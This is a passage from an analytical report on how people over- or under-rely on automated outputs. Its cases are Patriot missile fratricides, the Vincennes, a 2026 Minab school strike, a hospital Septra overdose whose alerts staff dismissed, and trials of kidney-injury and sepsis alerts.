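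The conditions in Iraq made false classifications especially likely to outnumber true ones. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, so a system that mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks. Even if there were only 200, fewer than one missile report in 20 would have been true. This estimate is rough because several batteries could report the same missile.

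This also suggests that the crews did not trust the machine blindly. They fired on two friendly aircraft but did not fire on the great majority of the false tracks, although some tracks may have disappeared before anyone had to decide, and others may not have threatened a defended area. Before the invasion, Riggs also saw a crew hold fire on a Navy F/A-18 when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. Riggs watched soldiers struggle to tell real missiles from false ones, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. Some crews clearly knew the system could be wrong, but they had no dependable way to tell when it was.

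Hawley's explanation has some support from later tests. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and a new coordination centre, and crews still made friendly-fire errors like those of 2003. However, Hawley's team had already found that the test crews were poorly prepared, so it is unclear whether bad design or bad training caused the errors. Hawley also had a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992 and the shootdowns vindicated him. His account fits the evidence, but nobody has compared well-trained and poorly trained crews in the same situation.

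After the shootdowns, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This removed the hidden link between readying a launcher and firing it. Crews also began to practise questioning the system's classifications, although Hawley wrote in 2017 that their training was still too short.

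More human control can leave a battery unable to respond in time. After White's death, the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission first. The restriction did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came during the invasion. He still favours a high level of automation against large missile attacks, when people would be too slow.

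### Why the Vincennes and Patriot need different remedies

Aegis displayed altitude readings, and the Vincennes's crew had to work out from them that the airliner was climbing. Patriot instead showed its operators a conclusion, a missile symbol, and they had to open a tab to see the measurements that might contradict it.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | Correct altitude readings | Wrong classification as an anti-radiation missile | False report of a ballistic missile |
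| **What people did** | Believed colleagues who reported a descent | Accepted the classification and fired | Accepted the report and readied launchers, which fired automatically |
| **Possible check** | Comparing altitude readings over time | Waiting for the flight path to change, or getting the wider air picture | Opening the speed tab, if the radar was tracking the aircraft itself |
| **Error** | Underreliance | Overreliance | Overreliance, and an order with an unintended effect |

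Fogarty thought that the Vincennes's captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis, but a Patriot crew that relied only on its computer would have fired. A display that made people trust the computer more, for instance with a larger symbol or a bolder label, might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot crews even more confident in a wrong answer.

Hawley noted that specialists had discussed the Vincennes widely, yet the Army's reviews of how people worked with Patriot never mentioned it. Studying the case would have helped only if the Army had drawn the right lesson. Believing the data was good advice for the Vincennes crew, but the Army was already training Patriot crews to go further and believe the system's interpretation of the data.

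A display that put the evidence beside the conclusion could have helped in both cases. On the Vincennes, an arrow could have shown that the aircraft was climbing. On Patriot, the speed could have appeared next to the missile symbol, along with a note that the battery had not queried Mode 1. The crew facing the Tornado would then have known that "no reply" meant only "no reply in Mode 4". No experiment has tested this design on the 2003 events. It might not have exposed a ghost target with a missile's speed, and the crew would have needed time to read it.

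On the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries, agreement seemed to be stronger evidence than it was. The Vincennes's air-warfare adviser trusted colleagues who repeated a false report of a descent, and the Patriot operators grew more confident as other batteries reported the same missile. One of the Army's remedies was to add a larger coordination centre to the Patriot battalion, which Hawley likened to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. Such a centre gives commanders a wider picture, but the Vincennes's commanders sat in one and still accepted the false reports.

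### The school strike in Minab, 2026

A more recent case may involve both a wrong output and correct warnings that people ignored. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two American officials who said a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Donald Trump later said, "I don't think it was us." Reported counts of the children killed range from about 120 to 168, the figure given by Iranian state media.

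The American military was using Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. It had recorded the school's site as an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note and the military's systems did not share information properly. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that intelligence officers should check older target data against newer imagery or other data.

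Three people described a different failure to CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, the software correctly warned staff about a wrong target record. According to Erfan (2026), in the partisan newsletter piece *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review also blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

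Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This could be true even if Maven wrongly presented the school as a military target, because the software might have processed an outdated record as its designers intended.

The role of AI in the strike is unclear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but the Oman Observer states that Claude does not directly create targets. Neither establishes that Claude or Maven selected the school. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed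 by AI* (2026). It is therefore unknown whether the people who approved the strike saw the alerts, what the alerts looked like, or how many others they had to handle that day. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the number of munitions that struck the school was still unclear and that there was no full list of the victims.

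## A correct overdose warning dismissed in a San Francisco hospital, 2013

On 26 July 2013 a 16-year-old boy entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine bowel examination. That evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets of an antibiotic he normally took one tablet at a time. The hospital's prescribing software had warned the doctor and the pharmacist of an overdose, but each had closed the warning. The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived, but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

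Robert Wachter, chief of UCSF's medical service, interviewed all the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015), as he explained in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015). The case is therefore much better documented than the Minab strike, although the staff already knew the outcome when he interviewed them.

### How one tablet became 38½

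The patient had NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, according to O'Reilly's *The Error*, a chapter of the book. He took one 160 mg tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day to prevent infections. Extracts from the book on the blog Isegoria explain how two hospital rules complicated this order.

Doctors had to prescribe by weight for children under 40 kg, and the patient weighed 38.6 kg. The admitting doctor, a resident (a doctor still in specialist training), therefore ordered 5 mg per kilogram, and the software calculated the dose:

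5 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 193 mg

The standard tablet contained 17% less than that. The second rule barred the pharmacist from approving an order if the dose had to change by more than 5% to fit the tablet, so he texted the doctor to reorder exactly 160 mg. She reopened the order, typed "160" and clicked "Accept". But the unit was mg/kg, because the hospital had made that the default for every child under 40 kg. The software multiplied by his weight again:

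160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

The order came out as 38½ tablets, about 39 times what the doctor meant to prescribe and 32 times the weight-based dose she had first ordered.

Wachter told Radio Health Journal's *Digitizing Medicine* (2015) that the unit should be as obvious as whether caps lock is on. The hospital could also have left the unit blank, so doctors had to choose one each time. Few systems do this, according to the book, because it would add many clicks.

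The process therefore failed at its first step, when the doctor entered the dose. The output was still correct, because the software compared the dose with normal limits and identified an overdose.

### Two people close the warning

The doctor saw an alert that the dose was too high and clicked out of it, according to Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist* explains that UCSF's rules required a pharmacist to approve every order before it reached a nurse. The pharmacist also got an alert and clicked out of it.

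The warning was one of many pop-up alerts at UCSF, where doctors received about 30,000 a month and pharmacists 160,000, or nearly four a minute, day and night. Most concerned nothing serious. The doctor had found the alerts a constant nuisance, according to O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, and even giving a feverish child Tylenol (paracetamol) every four hours set one off. A single click dismissed the warning of a 39-fold overdose, as it did the trivial alerts.

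Colleagues had also advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue*, a guide on AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The pharmacist was working in a cramped room with three others while alerts appeared for other drugs. Both had reason to expect a routine order, since the pharmacist had just asked for 160 mg and the doctor had just typed 160.

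They evidently noticed the box, because they closed it, but they probably didn't understand what this particular warning was about. A more prominent box might have helped, but only if the software had kept the trivial warnings less prominent. A warning that put "38½ tablets" next to "usual dose: 1 tablet" might also have been harder to misjudge, though nobody has tested this on the UCSF order.

### The robot and the bar code

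The order then went to a robot, installed in 2010 for $7 million, that took tablets from the shelves and sealed them in bar-coded packages. In a passage Nicholas Carr quotes on his blog, Rough Type, the pharmacist told Wachter that staff no longer checked the robot's work because it was so accurate. The robot packed exactly what the order specified. Wachter thinks a technician pouring the tablets out of a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on.

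The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was on an unfamiliar ward that night. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* reports that the dose seemed large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. When she scanned the first tablet, the system confirmed the full dose and prompted her to scan the rest. She told Wachter that the order seemed odd but the system around her kept signalling that it was right.

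The scan was also correct, in the narrow sense that the tablets in the nurse's hand matched the order. It does not check whether the order suits the patient, which was what she doubted. A message such as "matches the order; dose not checked" would have made the difference clear. Instead, the hospital's safety equipment gave her a reason to dismiss her doubts, which were justified.

Experienced professionals make similar mistakes. Wachter's book describes a flight simulator study by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, in which a warning light indicated an engine fire while several other instruments suggested a false alarm. All 21 pilots who saw the light shut down the healthy engine. Two-thirds of them later remembered seeing another indicator that confirmed the fire, although no other indicator had.

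About six hours after the boy took the tablets, he complained of numbness and tingling all over. The doctor on call looked through his medications and found the overdose. San Francisco's poison control centre had never heard of an accidental Septra overdose that large and could recommend little except watching him closely.

Wachter counts a case like this as harm from technology, but he thinks official figures often omit such cases. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, he cited a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology. He considers this too low, because people may not blame the software when a doctor ignores an alert after seeing 57 others that day. Wachter still says he would not go to a hospital without computerised prescribing, because illegible handwriting used to kill patients.

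### How many warnings clinicians override

Clinicians override most medication warnings, meaning they dismiss the warning and go ahead. A 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites a study in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings across healthcare systems, with a median of 87%. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) reports that studies repeatedly find override rates above 90% for allergy warnings in hospitals.

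The number of warnings can be high outside hospitals too. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review (DUR) alerts* counted 93,010 warnings that 73 pharmacists overrode in the last three months of 2024, or about 14 per pharmacist per calendar day. More than a quarter were about interactions between drugs and food. The pharmacists could choose from four reasons for an override, and they chose "Clinician Reviewed" 89% of the time, so it is hard to tell why they disagreed. They explained only 1.2% of their overrides of drug interaction warnings in writing, even though all of these warnings were about severe interactions between drugs that patients should not take together.

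Clinicians can have good reasons to override most warnings. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that clinicians in intensive care override about 90% of drug interaction warnings, and that 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the warnings are minor. Of every 100 warnings, then, clinicians accept about 10, reasonably override about 76 and override about 14 without such a clear justification, so they still dismiss more of the warnings that may matter than they accept.

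It also matters who judges the overrides. In the allergy studies, the people who judged overrides appropriate were often the prescribers who had made them. The UCSF doctor would presumably have considered hers appropriate too until the patient fell ill.

Some overrides do lead to harm. In a case on AHRQ PSNet, a resident meant to prescribe 500 mg of the epilepsy drug phenytoin once a day but did not notice that the software defaulted to three times a day. The patient took the triple dose for two days and had difficulty walking. Alert fatigue played a part, because the software warns about phenytoin doses far above normal. As at UCSF, a default setting in the software helped cause the error that the software then warned about.

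AHRQ PSNet's *Automated identification of antibiotic overdoses and adverse drug events* (2018) summarises a more systematic search, in which researchers reviewed every antibiotic prescription with an overridden warning at their institution. In many cases, an overdose reached the patient and caused symptoms. But few studies measure how much harm alert fatigue causes overall, so nobody knows how many such cases a typical hospital has.

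### What repetition does

High override rates don't necessarily show that clinicians wear out over time, as the term "alert fatigue" implies. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) cites a study in which clinicians overrode 86.3% of allergy warnings, with the rate rising over the years. Growing fatigue could explain the rise, but so could allergy records filling up with old, mild reactions that triggered more pointless warnings.

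*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes another study, in British hospitals, that compared nurses who received more than 20 warnings per shift with nurses who received fewer than ten. The nurses who received more warnings overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance. The paper cautions that the study relied on nurses' own reports at a single point in time. Nurses with more warnings may also have had sicker patients or less time.

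A 2017 study of primary care clinicians tested some of these explanations separately. According to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the clinicians overrode more warnings when one patient triggered several, but neither their overall workload nor growing familiarity with a particular warning made a difference. If that holds elsewhere, removing three trivial warnings from a patient's chart would help a clinician notice the fourth, even if she had spent years dismissing such warnings.

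### Fewer warnings, and better ones

The simplest remedy is to switch off warnings that hardly anyone needs. One large academic hospital showed clinicians an average of 48 warnings per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them, all but about four, clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut warnings by 75%, to about 12 per admission. If the four important warnings were still among them, the share worth reading rose from one in twelve to one in three. The hospital also reported that clinicians accepted the new system better.

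The strongest recent evidence comes from a trial in several intensive care units, which showed doctors only the drug interaction warnings that were highly relevant to intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk drug combinations given fell by 12–14%. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care. The effect is modest, but the trial measured which drugs patients received, which is more closely related to harm than how often doctors click on warnings.

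Machine learning can select warnings more precisely by comparing an order with what doctors usually prescribe for similar patients. Sheba Medical Center in Israel tested such a system, MedAware, against its older rule-based software. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware generated almost 100 times fewer warnings, which were five times more relevant and caused over eight times as many changes to prescriptions.

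The last figure is probably a rate per warning. If so, the total number of changes would have fallen to about 8% of what it was, because there were a hundredth as many warnings and each was eight times as likely to lead to a change. This could still be an improvement if most of the lost changes were unimportant, but we can't tell that from the figures. In a separate study at two academic medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have generated 68% of MedAware's 10,668 warnings. Reviewers checked a random sample against patients' charts and judged about 80% clinically valid. Such systems may therefore find errors that fixed rules miss, as well as reduce unnecessary warnings.

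Some filters learn which warnings clinicians usually dismiss and suppress them. This is risky because a dismissed warning may still be correct. At UCSF, two trained professionals dismissed the same correct warning, and a filter that learned from their clicks would have counted it as a false alarm twice. A safer filter would learn from what later happened to patients or from independent reviews of their charts, although both take longer to collect.

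Hospitals and software companies also have a legal reason to keep poor warnings. According to *Alert Fatigue*, developers fear being held liable if they remove a warning and a patient is then harmed. They are unlikely to be sued over the thousands of unnecessary warnings that made a doctor miss an important one.

### Severity tiers and hard stops

A severity tier gives serious warnings a different form from minor ones. The software might interrupt the doctor for a dangerous interaction and list a minor one at the side of the screen. Aircraft makers rank cockpit warnings similarly, and Wachter's book reports that pilots see any alert on well below 10% of flights. Australian prescribers and pharmacists interviewed for *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* said that a warning's relevance, content and visual display shape how they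 view it.

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same knowledge base of drug interactions. Only one displayed the warnings in tiers. Clinicians there accepted 29% of moderately severe warnings, against 10% at the other centre, and all of the most severe warnings, against 34%. The difference for the most severe warnings is little evidence that tiering persuaded clinicians, because the tiered system did not let them proceed past those warnings. The centres may also have differed in other ways, since the displays were not randomly assigned.

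A hard stop is a warning that blocks an order completely. It prevents doctors from dismissing the warning with a careless click, but it can also block a doctor who has a good reason to go ahead. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly hard-stop alert in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia. The alert made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Septra). The combination can cause dangerous bleeding, but some patients need both drugs.

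The alert changed behaviour far more than most warnings do. Clinicians held off on the second drug for at least ten minutes in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others.

The four delays show that a hard stop needs a quick way round it whenever some patients have a legitimate need for the order. They do not show that the alert did more harm than good, because the trial did not establish how many bleeds it prevented. Asking the doctor to type a reason before going ahead would still allow the order, but it takes time. The question can also become a formality, as it seems to have for the pharmacists who gave "Clinician Reviewed" as the reason for nine in ten overrides.

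The UCSF order was a much better candidate for a hard stop than the drug combination in Philadelphia. Doctors sometimes have to prescribe Septra with warfarin, but hardly any patient could need 38½ Septra tablets at once. A limit well above the highest normal dose would have blocked the order and returned the doctor to the field with the wrong unit. It would seldom have delayed anyone else's treatment.

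## Accurate kidney-injury alerts that did not help patients

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It has no simple remedy, unlike the UCSF overdose, which the doctor and the pharmacist could have prevented by correcting one number. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and clinicians often miss it because it causes no symptoms. Patients who have it are nearly ten times as likely to die in hospital, partly because the illnesses that damage kidneys are themselves dangerous. Many American health systems and Britain's National Health Service introduced automatic alerts for it, assuming that clinicians who recognised the injury would treat it better.

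### The trial at six hospitals

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested that assumption on 6,030 patients at six US hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. Their software applied the standard definition of acute kidney injury, which is based on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A patient meets the definition if creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times the lowest level of the previous seven days. The alert was therefore correct whenever the laboratory had measured creatinine correctly, which it had for all but 11 of the patients.

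The software randomly assigned each patient to alerts or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician authorized to enter orders opened the patient's record. It included an option to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and a link to a menu of tests, but it did not recommend a treatment for that particular patient. Once a clinician had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the pop-up did not appear again for that clinician for 48 hours. In the usual care group, the software recorded alerts without showing them to anyone. Like the Vanderbilt trial of suicide-risk alerts, this trial kept the output the same and changed only the display, but it was large enough to measure patient outcomes.

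Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts had a worsening injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The researchers had considered a 20% reduction large enough to justify interrupting clinicians. A benefit of that size is very unlikely given this result.

### More treatment without better results

Clinicians treated patients with alerts slightly differently from those without, which shows that they noticed the alerts. The difference may have been small because many clinicians already knew about the injury. Even without alerts, 63% of patients had the diagnosis in their records by the end of their stay. Wilson's lecture slides, *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients* (2025), include a "Grand Unified Theory of Electronic Alerts" whose first point is that the clinician already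 knows what is wrong.

Alerts had more room to improve care in a trial at a hospital in Nanjing, China, where clinicians recorded the diagnosis for only 27% of patients under usual care. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,208 patients. For those in the alert group, the system sent a message to clinicians' phones with general advice, such as stopping unnecessary drugs that can harm the kidneys. The table compares what clinicians did in the two trials. The figures for fluids and tests cover roughly the first day at Yale and the first two days in Nanjing.

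| Share of patients | Yale, usual care | Yale, alert | Nanjing, usual care | Nanjing, alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluids | 34.8% | 38.4% | 61.8% | 82.6% |
| Urine test | 14.9% | 17.0% | 13.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeat creatinine test | 85.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| Consultation with a kidney specialist | 23.9% | 23.8% | 20.5% | 23.4% |
| Diagnosis recorded | 63.0% | 70.0% | 27.3% | 49.9% |

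The Nanjing clinicians also gave anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, to fewer than half as many patients in the alert group as in the group without alerts. Yet kidney function changed by about the same amount in both groups. 19.9% of patients with alerts died in hospital, compared with 17.7% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Clinicians in Nanjing therefore seem to have seen the alert, believed it and done much of what it advised, but they had no treatment that reliably helps. Kidney injury has many causes, and fluids that help a dehydrated patient may harm one whose heart is failing. One weakness of the trial is that the alert system could not screen out everyone who was ineligible, so the researchers excluded more than half of the 4,536 patients after randomising them.

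Other kinds of decision support also change what clinicians do more often than they help patients. *The effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcomes* cites an overview in which 57% of studies found an effect on clinicians' behavior, but only 30% found a benefit for patients.

### The deaths at two hospitals

At Yale's two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the 6,030 patients, 15.6% of patients with alerts died within 14 days (59 of 379), compared with 8.6% of those without (33 of 386). At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts than without, about 7.9% compared with 9.0%.

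Wilson and colleagues suspected that the extra fluids had overloaded some patients' circulation, but accounting for fluids did not explain the deaths. Neither did drugs, specialist consultations or the type of clinician who saw the alert. The researchers also suspected alert fatigue, but the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths either. With only 92 deaths to analyse, these checks could easily have missed a real cause.

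The researchers suggested three further possibilities. The alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important problems. Large teaching hospitals may have safeguards that smaller hospitals lack, such as protections against wrong drug doses. Or clinicians may have felt they had to do something, whether or not the patient needed it, for fear of being sued for ignoring an alert.

The difference may also be due to chance. Its P value was 0.003, so if alerts had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in 1,000. But that figure is reliable only if the comparison was chosen in advance. The researchers had planned to examine each hospital separately, and grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and the trial measured several outcomes besides death. Multiplying 0.003 by 31 gives about 0.09,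 which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. This correction is crude and probably too harsh, because teaching status is a more natural way to group hospitals than most of the other 30.

Other evidence on whether the alerts caused harm is mixed. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of comparable patients at the non-teaching hospitals had died, the same share as in the usual care group. The usual care group's death rate was therefore probably not low by chance, though the alert group's may have been high by chance. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the risk ratio for death from 1.82 to 1.58 but did not remove it. In an earlier trial, 7.7% of patients with alerts died and 7.1% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* identifies that trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, as the first randomised test of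 kidney alerts, and reports that the alerts there did not change specialist consultations or testing either.

Wilson and colleagues called their findings on the deaths "hypothesis generating". They also wrote that the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to enrol patients without consent, "proved incorrect". The second statement is stronger than the evidence supports. A new trial in non-teaching hospitals, with deaths as its main outcome, would test that risk much better.

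### Naming the drugs to reconsider

The Yale team then tried a more specific message. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury at four hospitals. All were taking at least one of three types of drug: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs, or acid reducers called proton pump inhibitors. The alert prompted clinicians to stop these drugs.

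Within 24 hours, clinicians had stopped at least one of the drugs for 61.1% of patients with alerts and 55.9% of those without. Worsening injury, dialysis or death followed in 23.1% of patients with alerts and 25.3% of those without. The risk ratio was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.01, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It is also unclear whether naming the drugs made the alert more useful. The risk ratio was lower than the earlier trial's 1.02, but the two confidence intervals overlap, and the second trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients were sicker.

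Guidelines most strongly recommend stopping the painkillers, but clinicians already did so for 79% of patients under usual care, which left the alert little room to help. With alerts, the figure was 82%. The only group that seemed to benefit was patients on acid reducers, of whom 27% had a bad outcome with alerts and 31% without. The researchers estimated that stopping the acid reducer accounted for only about 11% of that apparent benefit. The alert may have prompted other improvements in care, or the result may be due to chance. One good result among three drug groups calls for some of the same caution as the deaths at the two hospitals, although here the researchers had chosen the groups in advance.

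Advice tailored to each patient did not significantly improve outcomes either. JAMA's *Early, individualized recommendations for hospitalized patients with acute kidney injury* (2024) summarises a trial in which a "kidney action team" sent individual recommendations through the records system. Clinicians carried out more of the recommended steps than under usual care, but the combined rate of worsening injury, dialysis and death did not fall significantly. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports on a trial that used an AI model to identify patients at risk and arrange early consultations with a kidney specialist, but this did not prevent kidney injury. Better wording alone is therefore unlikely to make kidney alerts effective. According to ConsultantLive's *KAT AKI tailored EHR alerts fail to improve AKI management*, Abinet Aklilu, who led the action-team trial, next wants to test recommendations for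 patients at high risk of severe injury, who may benefit more.

### Sepsis models that were wrong too often

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seems a better target for alerts because doctors can treat the infection, and delays are associated with worse outcomes. But no single blood test defines sepsis, so an alert based on a test result is not guaranteed to be correct. Some sepsis models have failed before the stage of presentation and use, by giving wrong outputs.

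The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a company that makes hospital records software. More than half of American hospitals use it, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In 2021, researchers at the university tested it on their own hospital's patients, a check called external validation, and found it less accurate than Epic had claimed. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a correct output. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A billing code can confirm that a patient had sepsis without showing when it began, so a model judged by such codes could get credit for an alert that came after doctors had started treatment.

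The model was also less accurate at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, including some of those that needed it most. Epic has since replaced it. In April 2026 a company spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that the current model can be adapted to each hospital and that researchers had validated it at four health systems. False alarms remain a problem for sepsis prediction, however. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found in 2026 that a model gave some advance warning of sepsis, but produced so many false positives that its usefulness may depend on choosing the alert threshold carefully.

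### Fast confirmation and survival

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) performed better in use. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it caught 82% of sepsis cases over two years at five American hospitals. Clinicians gave its 31,591 alerts far more attention than most medication warnings get. They evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% overall, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

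*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die if a clinician promptly confirmed the alert. The quick response may not explain the difference, because clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly. They may have confirmed sepsis sooner in patients with obvious symptoms, who were easier to diagnose and treat. Wards with more staff may also have responded faster and given better care in general.

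A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two wards each have 100 patients with sepsis, and prompt confirmation makes no difference to survival. On the well-staffed ward, 10% of patients die, and staff promptly confirm the alerts for 80 patients. On the understaffed ward, 20% die, and staff promptly confirm the alerts for 40. Of the 120 patients with prompt confirmation, 16 die (13.3%). Of the other 80, 14 die (17.5%). Prompt confirmation appears to lower the death rate by about four percentage points, even though it has no effect on survival.

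Researchers can adjust for how ill patients were, but it is harder to adjust for how busy a nurse was at the time. Bias can also make prompt confirmation seem less useful than it is, if staff respond fastest to the patients who look most likely to die.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The largest recent trial, SCREEN, took place at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia and was published in 2025. According to Critical Care Reviews, its alert used a simple rule instead of a machine learning model. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three danger signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts in random order until all had switched. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the nurse and the doctor both received the alert, and the hospitals had trained them in how to respond and expected them to acknowledge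 it.

Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% of those on wards with visible alerts died in hospital, compared with 3.1% of those on wards without them. After statistical adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. The results differ because the wards with visible alerts were mostly observed later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In that group, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Some adjustment was necessary, but the estimated benefit depends on whether the researchers' statistical model accounted for everything else that changed over those two years.

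The alerts changed care. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. Even after adjustment, visible alerts were also associated with higher rates of some complications, including new dialysis and infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. SCREEN is the best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives on ordinary wards, but its results also suggest that the extra treatment has harms.

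*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, an October 2026 review, describes another randomised trial, in which staff could see an alert for septic shock for one group of patients but not for the other. They gave early sepsis treatment to 39.0% of patients in one group and 38.9% in the other, and the time to antibiotics did not differ materially. The septic shock alert seems not to have changed treatment, whereas the kidney alerts in Nanjing changed treatment without improving patients' outcomes.

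*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 trial in San Diego in which a language model reviewed patients' records after treatment and gave emergency doctors feedback on their sepsis care. Compliance with a national quality measure was 82.9% with this feedback and 70.1% without it, according to Clinical Trials Arena, but deaths and intensive care admissions did not change significantly. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could have missed a worthwhile effect on deaths.

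Some of the more encouraging results come from systems that also alert someone who can act at once. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which software flagged possible sepsis and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports fewer deaths after a hospital system began automatically calling its rapid response team when a model predicted that a patient was deteriorating. Neither result separates the effect of accurate prediction from the effect of sending a pharmacist or rapid response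 team, who might have helped some of those patients without any model.

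## Showing confidence: probability scores for radiologists and the wording of chatbots

A sepsis or kidney alert either appears or doesn't, so the clinician can't see whether the patient barely crossed the threshold or passed it by a wide margin. Many systems therefore show how likely an output is to be right, so that people can follow strong advice and discount weak advice. In experiments this has worked less well than one might expect, partly because users have to interpret the probability and combine it with what they already know.

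### What each form asks of the user

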